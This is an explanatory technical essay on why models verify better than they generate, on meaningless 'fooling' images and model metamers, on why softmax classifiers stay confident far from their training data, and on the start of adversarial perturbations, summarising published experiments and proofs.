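Methods that improve a model with its own feedback usually assume the reverse of the paradox, that a model verifies answers better than it generates them. For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. An example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. With 20 points there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, but checking one only requires confirming that it visits every point once and that its 20 links exist.

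*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used this problem to test whether a language model must learn to generate correct answers in order to verify them. The verifier was a language model that scored each answer by how much training had raised its probability. The models learned to verify cycles accurately but could not generate them. This is possible because the score depends on the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises a correct route's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰, the route gets a high score, but the model would still generate it only once in ten billion attempts.

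For facts, the gap between verification and generation depends on how often the model has seen them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that they were reliably better at verifying the facts than at generating them, but only within a certain range of exposure. An earlier test found no gap on a set of factual questions, which *The Future of Facts* attributes to the model having seen those facts often enough for the gap to close. It also cites work in which generation appears to outpace verification, but says that work covers a different class of task.

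An imperfect verifier may not help much even when it is better than the generator. Suppose 1% of answers are right, and the verifier accepts all of those along with 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 198 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. Generating more answers doesn't change that proportion. Lean is useful as a verifier because it accepts almost no invalid proofs.

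### Checkable output and taste

Much of this evidence fits the hypothesis that models now generate well when someone can check the result, and less well when judging it takes taste. One possible reason is that in reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Newsroom America notes that this method has driven progress in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. People may also disagree about what is good. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer or compare it with another, and found that models' ratings matched human ratings less well where people's preferences differed.

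In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), models tried to invent a training technique as effective as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The score was the measured gain in performance, so it didn't depend on taste. The models' best attempts achieved only 15% of the gain from the human technique, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. One possible reason is that each idea took a lot of computing to test, whereas the proof checker Lean can test a proof step immediately with little computing. A measurable goal also doesn't indicate which idea to try next.

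GPT-6 Astra's token-budget mistake doesn't fit either, because it was easy to check. Looking at the empty answers would have revealed the cause. Part of the difficulty of open-ended work is noticing that a check is needed.

There are exceptions in the other direction too. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. From that single prompt, it made a video with a twist ending, and he saw creativity and judgement in it. This is one person's opinion of one video, and he also found areas where the model fell well behind people. But blind tests in which people couldn't distinguish AI-made text and images from human work also suggest that models can meet everyday standards of taste. The rapid rise on the Remote Labor Index is further evidence that models can improve quickly at work judged by people.

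Open-ended generation still lacks variety. A river metaphor can work well in a single answer, and its overuse shows only when hundreds of answers are compared. A program can count how often the metaphor appears, but training that scores one answer at a time doesn't penalize the repetition.

METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. Scoring is much closer to recognition than to open-ended generation, since the model only has to choose a number. The hard part was judging the argument, which a model would also need to do to write a good one.

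## Meaningless images that classifiers label with near-certainty

Fooling images, unlike adversarial examples, show nothing that people can recognise. Most come from a search in which a program changes an image many thousands of times and keeps the changes that raise the classifier's confidence. A long search can find very rare images, so its success doesn't show how a classifier treats a typical meaningless input. Unoptimised random noise is a better test.

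### Evolving images towards a label

Nguyen and colleagues ran the best-known search on two trained networks, a LeNet that misread 0.94% of the MNIST test digits and a copy of AlexNet with an error rate of 42.6% on ImageNet. Their program was an evolutionary algorithm that stored the best image so far for each class. It repeated three steps:

1. Pick a stored image at random and change it slightly, also at random.
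2. Run the classifier on the changed image.
3. For every class in which the new image gets a higher probability than the stored one, store the new image instead.

Nguyen and colleagues represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value starts out random and changes independently, so the images look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates. One change to this network alters many pixels, which produces regular patterns. For example, passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve makes the picture symmetrical from left to right, and passing the vertical one through a sine wave makes it repeat from top to bottom. Users of the website Picbreeder had already bred recognisable pictures with this encoding by selecting the ones they liked, and the researchers hoped that their program would find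 recognisable pictures too.

On digits, the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images for all ten classes that LeNet labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. The indirect encoding was just as successful. ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations of direct encoding, median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99%. The indirect encoding, which produces regular patterns, reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real test photographs and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. AlexNet was therefore about as confident about a typical regular pattern as about a typical photograph it labelled correctly.

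Many of the regular patterns contain features of their class. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. The search only has to find features that separate one class from the other 999, and it is not rewarded for assembling them into an object. Some patterns repeat a feature, such as a pair of fox ears, many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly. They took this as a sign that the network responds more to small and medium-sized features than to an object's overall structure, since real photographs rarely contain so many pairs of fox ears.

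The search did worst on cats and dogs. ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds, so dog-like features may raise the logits of several classes, and softmax then splits the probability among them. Or the large number of cat and dog photographs may have made the network harder to fool on those classes. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Whether one network's fooling images work on another

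A second network sometimes gives a fooling image the same label as the first, which suggests that these images do not depend only on accidents in one network's weights. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with regular patterns. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the top label for 64.4% of the images, and two LeNets agreed on 46.0%. Agreement was lower between different designs. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would produce a match about 0.1% of the time.

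High confidence transferred between the two copies of AlexNet less often than the label did. Both were at least 99% confident in the same label for only 6.1% of the images. Combining networks gave limited protection. When the program had to raise the average confidence of three different networks, it still found images with an average of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Newer networks and nearly blank images

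In the *SPOOF* experiments, Gupta and colleagues repeated both searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and also gave them more tries. Their own method is simpler. It starts with a black image, sets one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel to a random level, and keeps the change only if the probability of the target class rises. These are the median confidences across the 1,000 classes:

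| Search | Tries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular patterns | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Regular patterns | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Pixel by pixel from noise | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Pixel by pixel from noise | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Nearly black images | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The third and fourth rows show that AlexNet seemed to resist static in the 2015 result only because the search was too short. Its median confidence was about 20%, but rose above 99% with about six times as many tries. The transformer was more vulnerable than AlexNet except to regular patterns, which AlexNet labeled with more confidence. The nearly black images needed changes to only 1% to 4% of their pixels.

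These three networks date from 2012 to 2020. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on more recent kinds of model. One was a version of CLIP, which turns pictures and captions into embeddings and matches them by cosine similarity. Starting from a white image, the search changed about 0.3% of the colour values. The resulting images had an average similarity of 0.33 to captions such as "a photo of a [class name]". Real photographs of those classes averaged 0.27, and a plain white image 0.18. For 94.1% of the images, the intended caption ranked first out of 1,000. Similarity isn't a probability, so a high score is closely related to a confident label but not equivalent to one.

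The search also worked on DINOv3, which learns from images without captions, and on BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. For 91.2% of 500 radiology reports, a nearly black image made for the report matched it better than the patient's own chest X-ray did. The rate was 55.2% on a second collection, which used published figure captions. In another test, the researchers added 1,000 nearly blank images to 1.28 million photographs. When they searched the collection using a caption for each class, the nearly blank image made for that class ranked first 32.1% of the time.

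The same number of random changes left the intended caption near the middle of the ranking, so the effect depends on the search. Cropping, blurring or compressing the images weakened the effect, and images made for one model rarely worked on another. When the researchers showed one of the BiomedCLIP images to Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that accepts pictures, it correctly answered that the image was black and had no diagnostic content. But nobody had optimised that image against Qwen3-VL, so the answer doesn't show that the model would resist images optimised against it.

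### Training on fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues found that training networks with fooling images as a separate class did not protect them against new ones. They added 6,000 regular patterns to MNIST as an eleventh class, trained a new LeNet and repeated the search for fooling images. They then added 1,000 of the new fooling images, trained another network and searched again, continuing up to the fifteenth network. By then fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but the search still reached a median confidence of 99.15%. The median had fallen below 80% in two of the rounds, but it recovered in the next round each time.

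On ImageNet the remedy worked much better. After Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network with 9,000 patterns in an extra class, the median confidence the search reached fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. An extra class of ordinary size did not prevent fooling, so they used one about seven times as large. Accuracy on real photographs stayed the same.

They suspected that the two datasets gave different results because computer-made patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. To see what the new network had learned, they gave it 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the extra class. So it had learned to recognise the style of the indirect encoding, even in pictures of recognisable things. That makes the fall to 11.7% less reassuring, because a search that produces a different style of image might still fool the network.

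Gupta and colleagues got much weaker results from retraining. After they retrained AlexNet with an extra class for fooling images, its median confidence in regular patterns fell only from 91% to 84%. They adjusted only the last layer of each network, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, which may explain much of the difference. The one clear success was ResNet-50 against pixel-by-pixel static, where median confidence fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. But when they tripled the number of tries in the search for nearly black images, confidence exceeded 97% on all three retrained networks.

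### Noise that nobody optimised

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that on small datasets it is hardly necessary to search for meaningless images that fool a classifier. They ran 10,000 images of random noise, which they called "rubbish class" examples, through classifiers trained on MNIST, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%.

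| Classifier | Noise images with an error | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Same network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Single layer with softmax | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | 0% | No errors |

The second row shows that softmax is only part of the problem. Separate outputs need not sum to 1, so they can all be close to zero, yet the network still made an error on two thirds of the images. The single-layer result shows that the errors don't require depth either. A radial basis function network, much like the output layer of the original LeNet-5, gives a high score only to inputs near a stored template, so it had low confidence in all the noise.

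A network trained on small colour photographs in ten classes made an error on 93.4% of noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4%. About half of the wrong labels were "frog", and none were "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck". Getting any wrong label from noise is therefore easier than finding an image for every class, as Nguyen and colleagues set out to do. However, when backpropagation was used to find which way to change each pixel, a single small step made the network assign noise to a chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. Even for "airplane", the hardest class, about four attempts were enough.

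Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called evolutionary search "overkill", though they acknowledged that ImageNet might need it. They drew their noise from a bell curve, which produces values that a digital image cannot contain, such as negative brightness. After training on noise, the network made no errors on plain noise but still failed on noise altered by the single step.

### Do people see anything in them?

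Researchers had seldom tested whether people find fooling images meaningless, although this is part of the definition. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 48 of the regular patterns to about 200 people online. They told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess which of two labels it had chosen. The wrong label was taken from another of the 48 pictures. Participants picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

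In a harder version, participants chose from all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them did better than chance. The result was similar when the question was simply "What is this?" Even with eight static images, 81% of participants matched the images to the machine's labels more often than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these percentages count people who beat chance, by however little. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random gets one right on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, plus half of those with exactly one. For blindfolded participants, that gives

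$$P(X \ge 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X = 1) \approx 26\% + 19\% = 45\%$$

where X is the number of matches. The average participant actually agreed with the machine on about 10% of the pictures. That is well above the 2% expected from guessing, but none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed on even half of them. A few pictures, such as a chain-link fence, really do look like their label. On 21 of the 48, agreement was no better than chance.

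Dujmović and colleagues then varied the other labels people could choose from. AlexNet had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and people can pick that label over random alternatives from the colour alone. The researchers replaced the random alternatives with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit the curve about as well, and did the same for nine other pictures. On average, people agreed with AlexNet 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with the competing ones, where guessing would give 25%.

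For other images, agreement between people and networks was no better than chance. These were Nguyen and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel digits and new images of static that Dujmović and colleagues made to fool two ImageNet networks. Dujmović and colleagues also collected images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. Any two of the networks agreed on such an image more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were competitive.

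This criticism doesn't undermine Zhou and Firestone's most interesting argument, which is that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier can't express the difference because it has to choose from its list of labels. This helps explain why it calls a golden blob a "bagel" and not a "roof", but not why it is so confident. Softmax allows a classifier to spread its probability over many labels, as the participants did with their choices, but AlexNet gave more than 99% to "volcano" even though all the competing labels were on its list.

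### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

The fooling experiments measure only a network's final answer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied the layers before it in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded the activity that a real photograph produced in a chosen layer, then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced almost the same activity there. They called the result a model metamer, after metamers in colour vision, which are colours that look identical to people but consist of different wavelengths of light.

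Every later layer depends on the matched one, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. Any program that reads only those later layers will also respond to both in nearly the same way. The procedure does not push the image away from what people would recognise. If the network discarded only the details that people ignore, such as lighting or viewing angle, a metamer of a bear should still look like a bear.

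People could recognize metamers from early layers, but those from late layers mostly looked like noise. When people sorted the late-layer metamers into 16 categories, their accuracy was close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. This held for all ten ordinary image classifiers that Feather and colleagues tested, including some trained on much larger datasets than ImageNet. Networks trained without labels did no better, so training on labels can't be the whole cause. Metamers from speech-recognition networks also sounded like noise.

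Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers too. This suggests that each network ignores its own set of differences between images, including some that the task doesn't require it to ignore. If so, people should find a metamer easier to recognise when it is made for several networks at once. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that this is true for groups of convolutional networks but not for groups of transformers.

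Adversarial training, in which a network learns to give slightly altered images their correct labels, made metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than real photographs. Training on random alterations of the same size didn't help. The adversarially trained networks that best resisted attacks did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers. In the McGovern Institute's *Study* (2023), a news article about the work, Feather said of adversarial training, "we don't really know why it has that effect".

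People might also have metamers that only one person can recognise. Nobody can check, because making them would require detailed access to that person's brain activity. Feather and colleagues still think the comparison with people is fair, because changes to training and design made the networks' peculiarities much smaller, which suggests that a system can recognise objects without them.

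## Why confidence stays high far from the training data

Softmax compares a classifier's listed classes only with each other, and training controls the network's outputs only near the training images. Farther away, the logits of many common networks keep growing. These facts explain much of the high confidence classifiers assign to images of static, but researchers disagree about how much, because confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar photographs.

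### A ratio between the listed classes

Suppose "cat" and "dog" are a classifier's only classes and are equally common. Write p(x|cat) for the probability of the image x among pictures of cats. For a certain square of static, let p(x|cat) be 10⁻⁹ and p(x|dog) be 10⁻¹². A classifier with perfectly accurate probabilities would output

$$p(\text{cat}|x) = \frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-9} + 10^{-12}} \approx 0.999$$

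The static is very improbable under both classes, but it is 1,000 times more probable as a cat than as a dog, so the classifier assigns 99.9% to cat. A photograph with probabilities of 10⁻³ under cat and 10⁻⁶ under dog would also get 99.9%, because the classifier's confidence depends only on the ratio.

Confidence in the static would be low only if the static were about equally probable under "cat" and "dog", and small differences across many pixels can easily make one probability much larger than the other. Suppose the 784 pixels of a small image are independent and each is 1% more probable under "cat" than under "dog". The whole image is then 1.01⁷⁸⁴, or about 2,400, times as probable under "cat", which gives "cat" a probability of 99.96%.

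Softmax discards the overall level of the logits in the same way. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) compares two test photographs that a ResNet labelled with 100% and 99.8% confidence. The highest logit was about 32 for the first photograph, which the network labelled correctly, and about 14 for the second, whose true class it ranked 27th. So the level of the logits can help identify errors that the softmax confidence does not reveal. But cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so ordinary training does nothing to make their overall level a reliable measure of p(x).

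### Regions without an outer edge

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) shrinks the MNIST digits to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, about the smallest size at which people can still read them. Even at this size there are 2⁸¹ possible images, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. A classifier has to label all of them, so each digit gets 2.4 × 10²³ images on average, while the training set has only about 6,000 examples of each.

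Training places a boundary between two classes because their examples need different labels. On the far side of a class, where there are no examples of anything else, the loss doesn't penalize the network for extending the class's region indefinitely. If cats lie to the right of dogs in some feature space, a single line can separate the training images perfectly, and the network then labels everything to the right of that line "cat", however far away.

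Nguyen and colleagues suggested that fooling images lie deep inside such regions, but pointed out that these images could instead have received low confidence in every class. A large region therefore explains why a meaningless image gets some label but not why the confidence is 99%, which depends on the logits' values far from the training data.

### Logits that grow with distance

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term. The difference between its logits is a weighted sum of the input values. Multiplying every value by 5 moves the input further from the training data and also multiplies the difference by 5. If the difference was 2, confidence rises from 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88.1%, to 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 99.995%.

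Such confidence can even be correct if the classifier only has to choose between the classes it was trained on. Suppose an image feature follows a bell curve centred on 1 for cats and on −1 for dogs, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact logit difference is then twice the feature's value. At a value of 1, the probability of "cat" is 88.1%, and at 5 it is 99.995%, even though a value of 5 is about 3,000 times rarer among cats than a value of 1. This near-certainty is justified if every input must be a cat or a dog, but it is an error if the input could be something else.

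Many deep networks consist of linear pieces, usually because they use ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU unit is linear on either side of the point where it switches on, so a network of them is linear between its switching points. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns x² from inputs between −3 and 3. Within that range, it can follow the curve closely by joining many short straight lines. Beyond 3, there is no training data to make it bend, so it continues roughly along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of the correct 36. A network that learns |x| can continue correctly because |x| consists of two straight lines.

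### The theorem for ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the growth of confidence in the linear example carries over to deep ReLU networks. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The theorem states that

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\;\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

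where f_k is the logit of class k. In other words, confidence gets as close to 100% as one likes. The theorem has these conditions:

- The network may have fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average or max pooling, and ReLU or its "leaky" variant, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. The logits must come directly from a final linear layer.
- In no linear region may two classes have logits that respond to the input in exactly the same way.
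- The input can grow without limit.

"Almost any" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth. The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each one every logit is a linear function plus a constant. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. A ray from the origin therefore can't leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
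2. In this last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k contains the region's weights for that class and a_k is a constant. One class has the largest v_k · x, so its logit grows fastest.
3. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. The constants soon stop mattering, and softmax pushes its probability towards 100%.

For example, let two logits along a ray be 0.5α and 0.3α + 1. They are equal at α = 5, where each class gets 50%. At α = 50 the first logit is larger by 9, and its class gets 99.99%. Dividing all logits by a fixed number, a common way to improve calibration, only makes the probability approach 100% more slowly as α grows.

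Hein and colleagues considered it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break the second condition. A network would break it if all its relevant units switched off in some direction, leaving the logits constant. Something close to this can happen in very small networks. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 networks on x² with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers. The output grew without limit in both directions in 14 of them and levelled off on one side in the remaining one.

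Large modern networks often include layer normalisation, which the theorem doesn't cover. This step subtracts the average from a layer's values and divides by their spread, so (2, 4, 6) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. They proved that one layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps its output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded at any distance from the training data. In their experiments, the outputs of small networks of ordinary width also levelled off.

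A classifier can be confident even when its logits are bounded. With two classes, a lead of 10 for one logit over the other gives 99.995% confidence. Vision transformers contain layer normalisation, which limits the size of their logits, yet Gupta and colleagues easily fooled one, so fooling images can't require logits that grow without limit.

### Pixel values have limits

Hein and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so can't be scaled up indefinitely. To test what happens near and beyond those limits, they multiplied random noise by the smallest factor that raised confidence to 99.9%. In a related test, they clipped the scaled noise to valid pixel values and counted how often confidence still exceeded 95%.

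| Training images | Average confidence in test images | Average confidence in blurred noise | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Clipped noise above 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

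The last column shows that valid images can also get very high confidence, but clipping changes the image. At a factor of 8.1, clipping would set about 88% of the values in uniform noise to the maximum, leaving a mostly white picture with scattered darker or coloured pixels. The theorem describes a straight path away from the data, and clipping moves the image off that path, so the theorem can't explain the network's confidence in the clipped picture.

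The blurred noise in the third column had valid pixel values from the start. All four networks were less confident in it than in their test images, but their confidence was still far above the 10% or 1% that an even spread over the classes would give. The MNIST figure is much lower than in the test by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who drew their noise from a bell curve. Their noise has a length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values) of about 28, compared with about 9 for a typical MNIST digit. Its greater distance from the training data may explain part of the difference, although the networks and the kinds of noise also differed.

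The theorem explains why rescaling the logits can't keep a ReLU network's confidence low everywhere. It also explains why inputs with extreme values are risky, which matters for data without natural limits, such as some sensor readings. It doesn't show that a typical unfamiliar photograph gets a confident label, or how far from the training data the confident region begins. Nor does it explain the evolved patterns or the nearly black images, which all had valid pixel values. Those images show that confident regions also exist within the valid pixel range, where the network's function still changes slope in many places.

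### Networks that lose confidence with distance

High confidence far from the data is not a property of softmax alone. In a radial basis function network, the logits depend on the distance to stored points x_l, such as training images:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}$$

Here α_kl is the weight of stored point l for class k, and γ sets how quickly the point's influence fades with distance. Far from every stored point, all the logits approach zero, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

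Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let A be the largest total difference between two classes' weights. Every probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest stored point satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

With ten classes, A = 20 and γ = 1, every class gets between 9% and 11% once r exceeds about 2.3.

These networks have low confidence far from the training data, but they generalise poorly because distance between pixel values is a bad measure of similarity. Suppose a "1" is a white stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 tall on a black background. Moving it two pixels to the right changes 80 pixels, so the distance is √80, or about 8.9. Deleting the stroke changes only 40 pixels, a distance of about 6.3. A network whose confidence drops at a distance of 7 will therefore classify the blank image as a "1"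 with more confidence than the moved stroke.

Linear units, by contrast, respond to any input with enough of the right feature. This helps them recognise new examples, but it also leaves the region they respond to unbounded. A shallow radial basis network averaged only 60.6% confidence on ordinary MNIST test digits. The deeper networks tried with similar units had high error even on their training images if they were selective enough to resist confident errors.

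### Whether softmax can express unfamiliarity

A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous, while a picture of a shoe is unfamiliar to a digit classifier. Researchers call uncertainty from ambiguity aleatoric and uncertainty from unfamiliarity epistemic. Many hold that softmax can represent only aleatoric uncertainty. Akhavan Attar and colleagues collected 17 criticisms of softmax as a measure of uncertainty, many of them from an earlier list by Pearce and colleagues. In one, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani write that people often "erroneously" interpret the softmax output as model confidence. In another, Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues call softmax entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, "inherently inappropriate to capture epistemic uncertainty".

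Pearce and colleagues compiled their list to dispute it. If softmax contained no information about unfamiliarity, a random familiar image would get higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one only 50% of the time. The usual test measures this rate, and published results for plain softmax confidence ranged from 75% to 99%. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar images typically added only 1 to 5 points.

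Their explanation starts with the features in the network's last hidden layer. Let z be the list of feature values, ‖z‖ its length, and θ the angle between z and the weights of the best-fitting class. If the classes' weights point in evenly spread directions and the other classes all fit equally badly, then

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\lVert z\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+\cos\theta\right)}}$$

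In an example with ten classes and invented feature values, a familiar image with a feature length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 gets a confidence of 99.96%, while an unfamiliar one with a length of 4 and a cosine of 0.5 gets 56%. A deep network works like a filter for the features that distinguish its classes. If those classes are digits, a picture of a shoe usually contains fewer of these features, or contains them in unusual combinations. When Pearce and colleagues ran about 100 million random 9 by 9 images through a digit classifier, the images with the highest confidence contained rough traces of digits.

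This formula is compatible with the theorem. Multiplying an image by a large number makes z longer and raises confidence, but replacing the image with an unfamiliar photograph usually makes z shorter. Pearce and colleagues argue that diagrams with only two input dimensions are misleading because there are hardly any features to filter and the obvious way to move away from the training data is to scale it up.

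In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in eight datasets of images and text. As inputs became less familiar, predictions tended to move towards the best guess a network could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, this guess is the frequency of each label in the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes. The features shrank in the later layers, so the constants the network adds at each layer had more influence on the output. Their supporting theory covers only inputs of limited size, so it doesn't contradict Hein and colleagues.

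Rocha and colleagues partly attribute the difference between the two results to normalisation. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw the same trend in networks without normalisation. Rocha and colleagues also note that softmax probabilities cannot grow without limit, but one of them can still approach 100%.

The drift towards label frequencies has clear exceptions. Images altered to mislead an MNIST classifier produced larger features than normal digits did, and predictions further from the label frequencies. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as Kang and colleagues added speckled noise, and they suspect that it treated uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong response if it contains a feature the network uses, and a search that keeps whatever raises confidence should find such inputs.

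Pearce and colleagues also estimated why softmax fails. They trained a ResNet on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar data. Softmax's average detection score was 88.4%. Scoring each image by how common its final features were among the training images raised the average to 92.6%. They attributed this 4.2-point gain to softmax being overconfident about unusual features or confusing ambiguity with unfamiliarity. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points short of a perfect score to feature overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce nearly the same features, so no calculation on those features can tell the images apart. Feather and colleagues deliberately created such overlap with the metamers they made from noise.

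This division assumes that the estimate of which features are common was accurate, and the results differ greatly between datasets. Overlap accounted for only 0.5 points on MNIST digits and 1.5 on pictures of clothing, while the softmax problems accounted for 3.2 and 9.7. The growth of confidence away from the training features may therefore matter more on simple datasets.

Even when confidence gives good detection scores, the same confidence can also have different causes. A classifier may be 50% confident because a digit is halfway between a 4 and a 9, or because the image shows a shoe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label to assign, whereas detection is about whether the input comes from a different source. It calls using the first to determine the second "fundamentally flawed", even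 if the two often agree.

They agree most often when the familiar images are easy to label, as in the collections Pearce and colleagues chose. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) contrasts their results with an experiment on data that contained many ambiguous images as well as unfamiliar ones. In that experiment, softmax entropy took arbitrary values on the unfamiliar images and could not separate them from the familiar ones.

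## Small changes to real images that flip the label

To make an adversarial example, someone takes an image x that the classifier f labels correctly and adds a small change δ that makes the label wrong, although a person would still name the same object:

$$f(x+\delta) \ne f(x), \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here δ_i is the change to the i-th colour value, and ε is the largest change allowed to any one value. Some researchers limit the length of δ instead.

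Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in 2013. They used an optimisation program that reliably found small changes that increased a network's error. People could not see these changes in ImageNet photographs. An image made for one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design or different training photographs. Single-layer classifiers, which are almost entirely linear, had the same weakness. This counts against early explanations that blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting.

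### Many tiny changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed that networks are too linear, not too nonlinear. Take a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of n inputs. Adding δ changes the score by the sum of w_iδ_i, where w_i is the weight of input i. To raise the score as much as possible, an attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. If the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by

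$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon\,|w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives an example with ten inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1. The original score is −3, which gives the class a probability of 5%. Changing each input by 0.5 raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88%.

A photograph has many more inputs, so each change can be much smaller. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight is 0.01 and each value changes by ε = 0.007, the score rises by about 10.5. In a two-class problem, that raises a confidence of 5% to over 99.9%.

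Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the sign of each change is random, the score typically moves by εm√n, or about 0.03, which is 388 times less than when each sign is chosen to push the score in the same direction. A classifier can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail on an image that someone has altered deliberately by the same amount.

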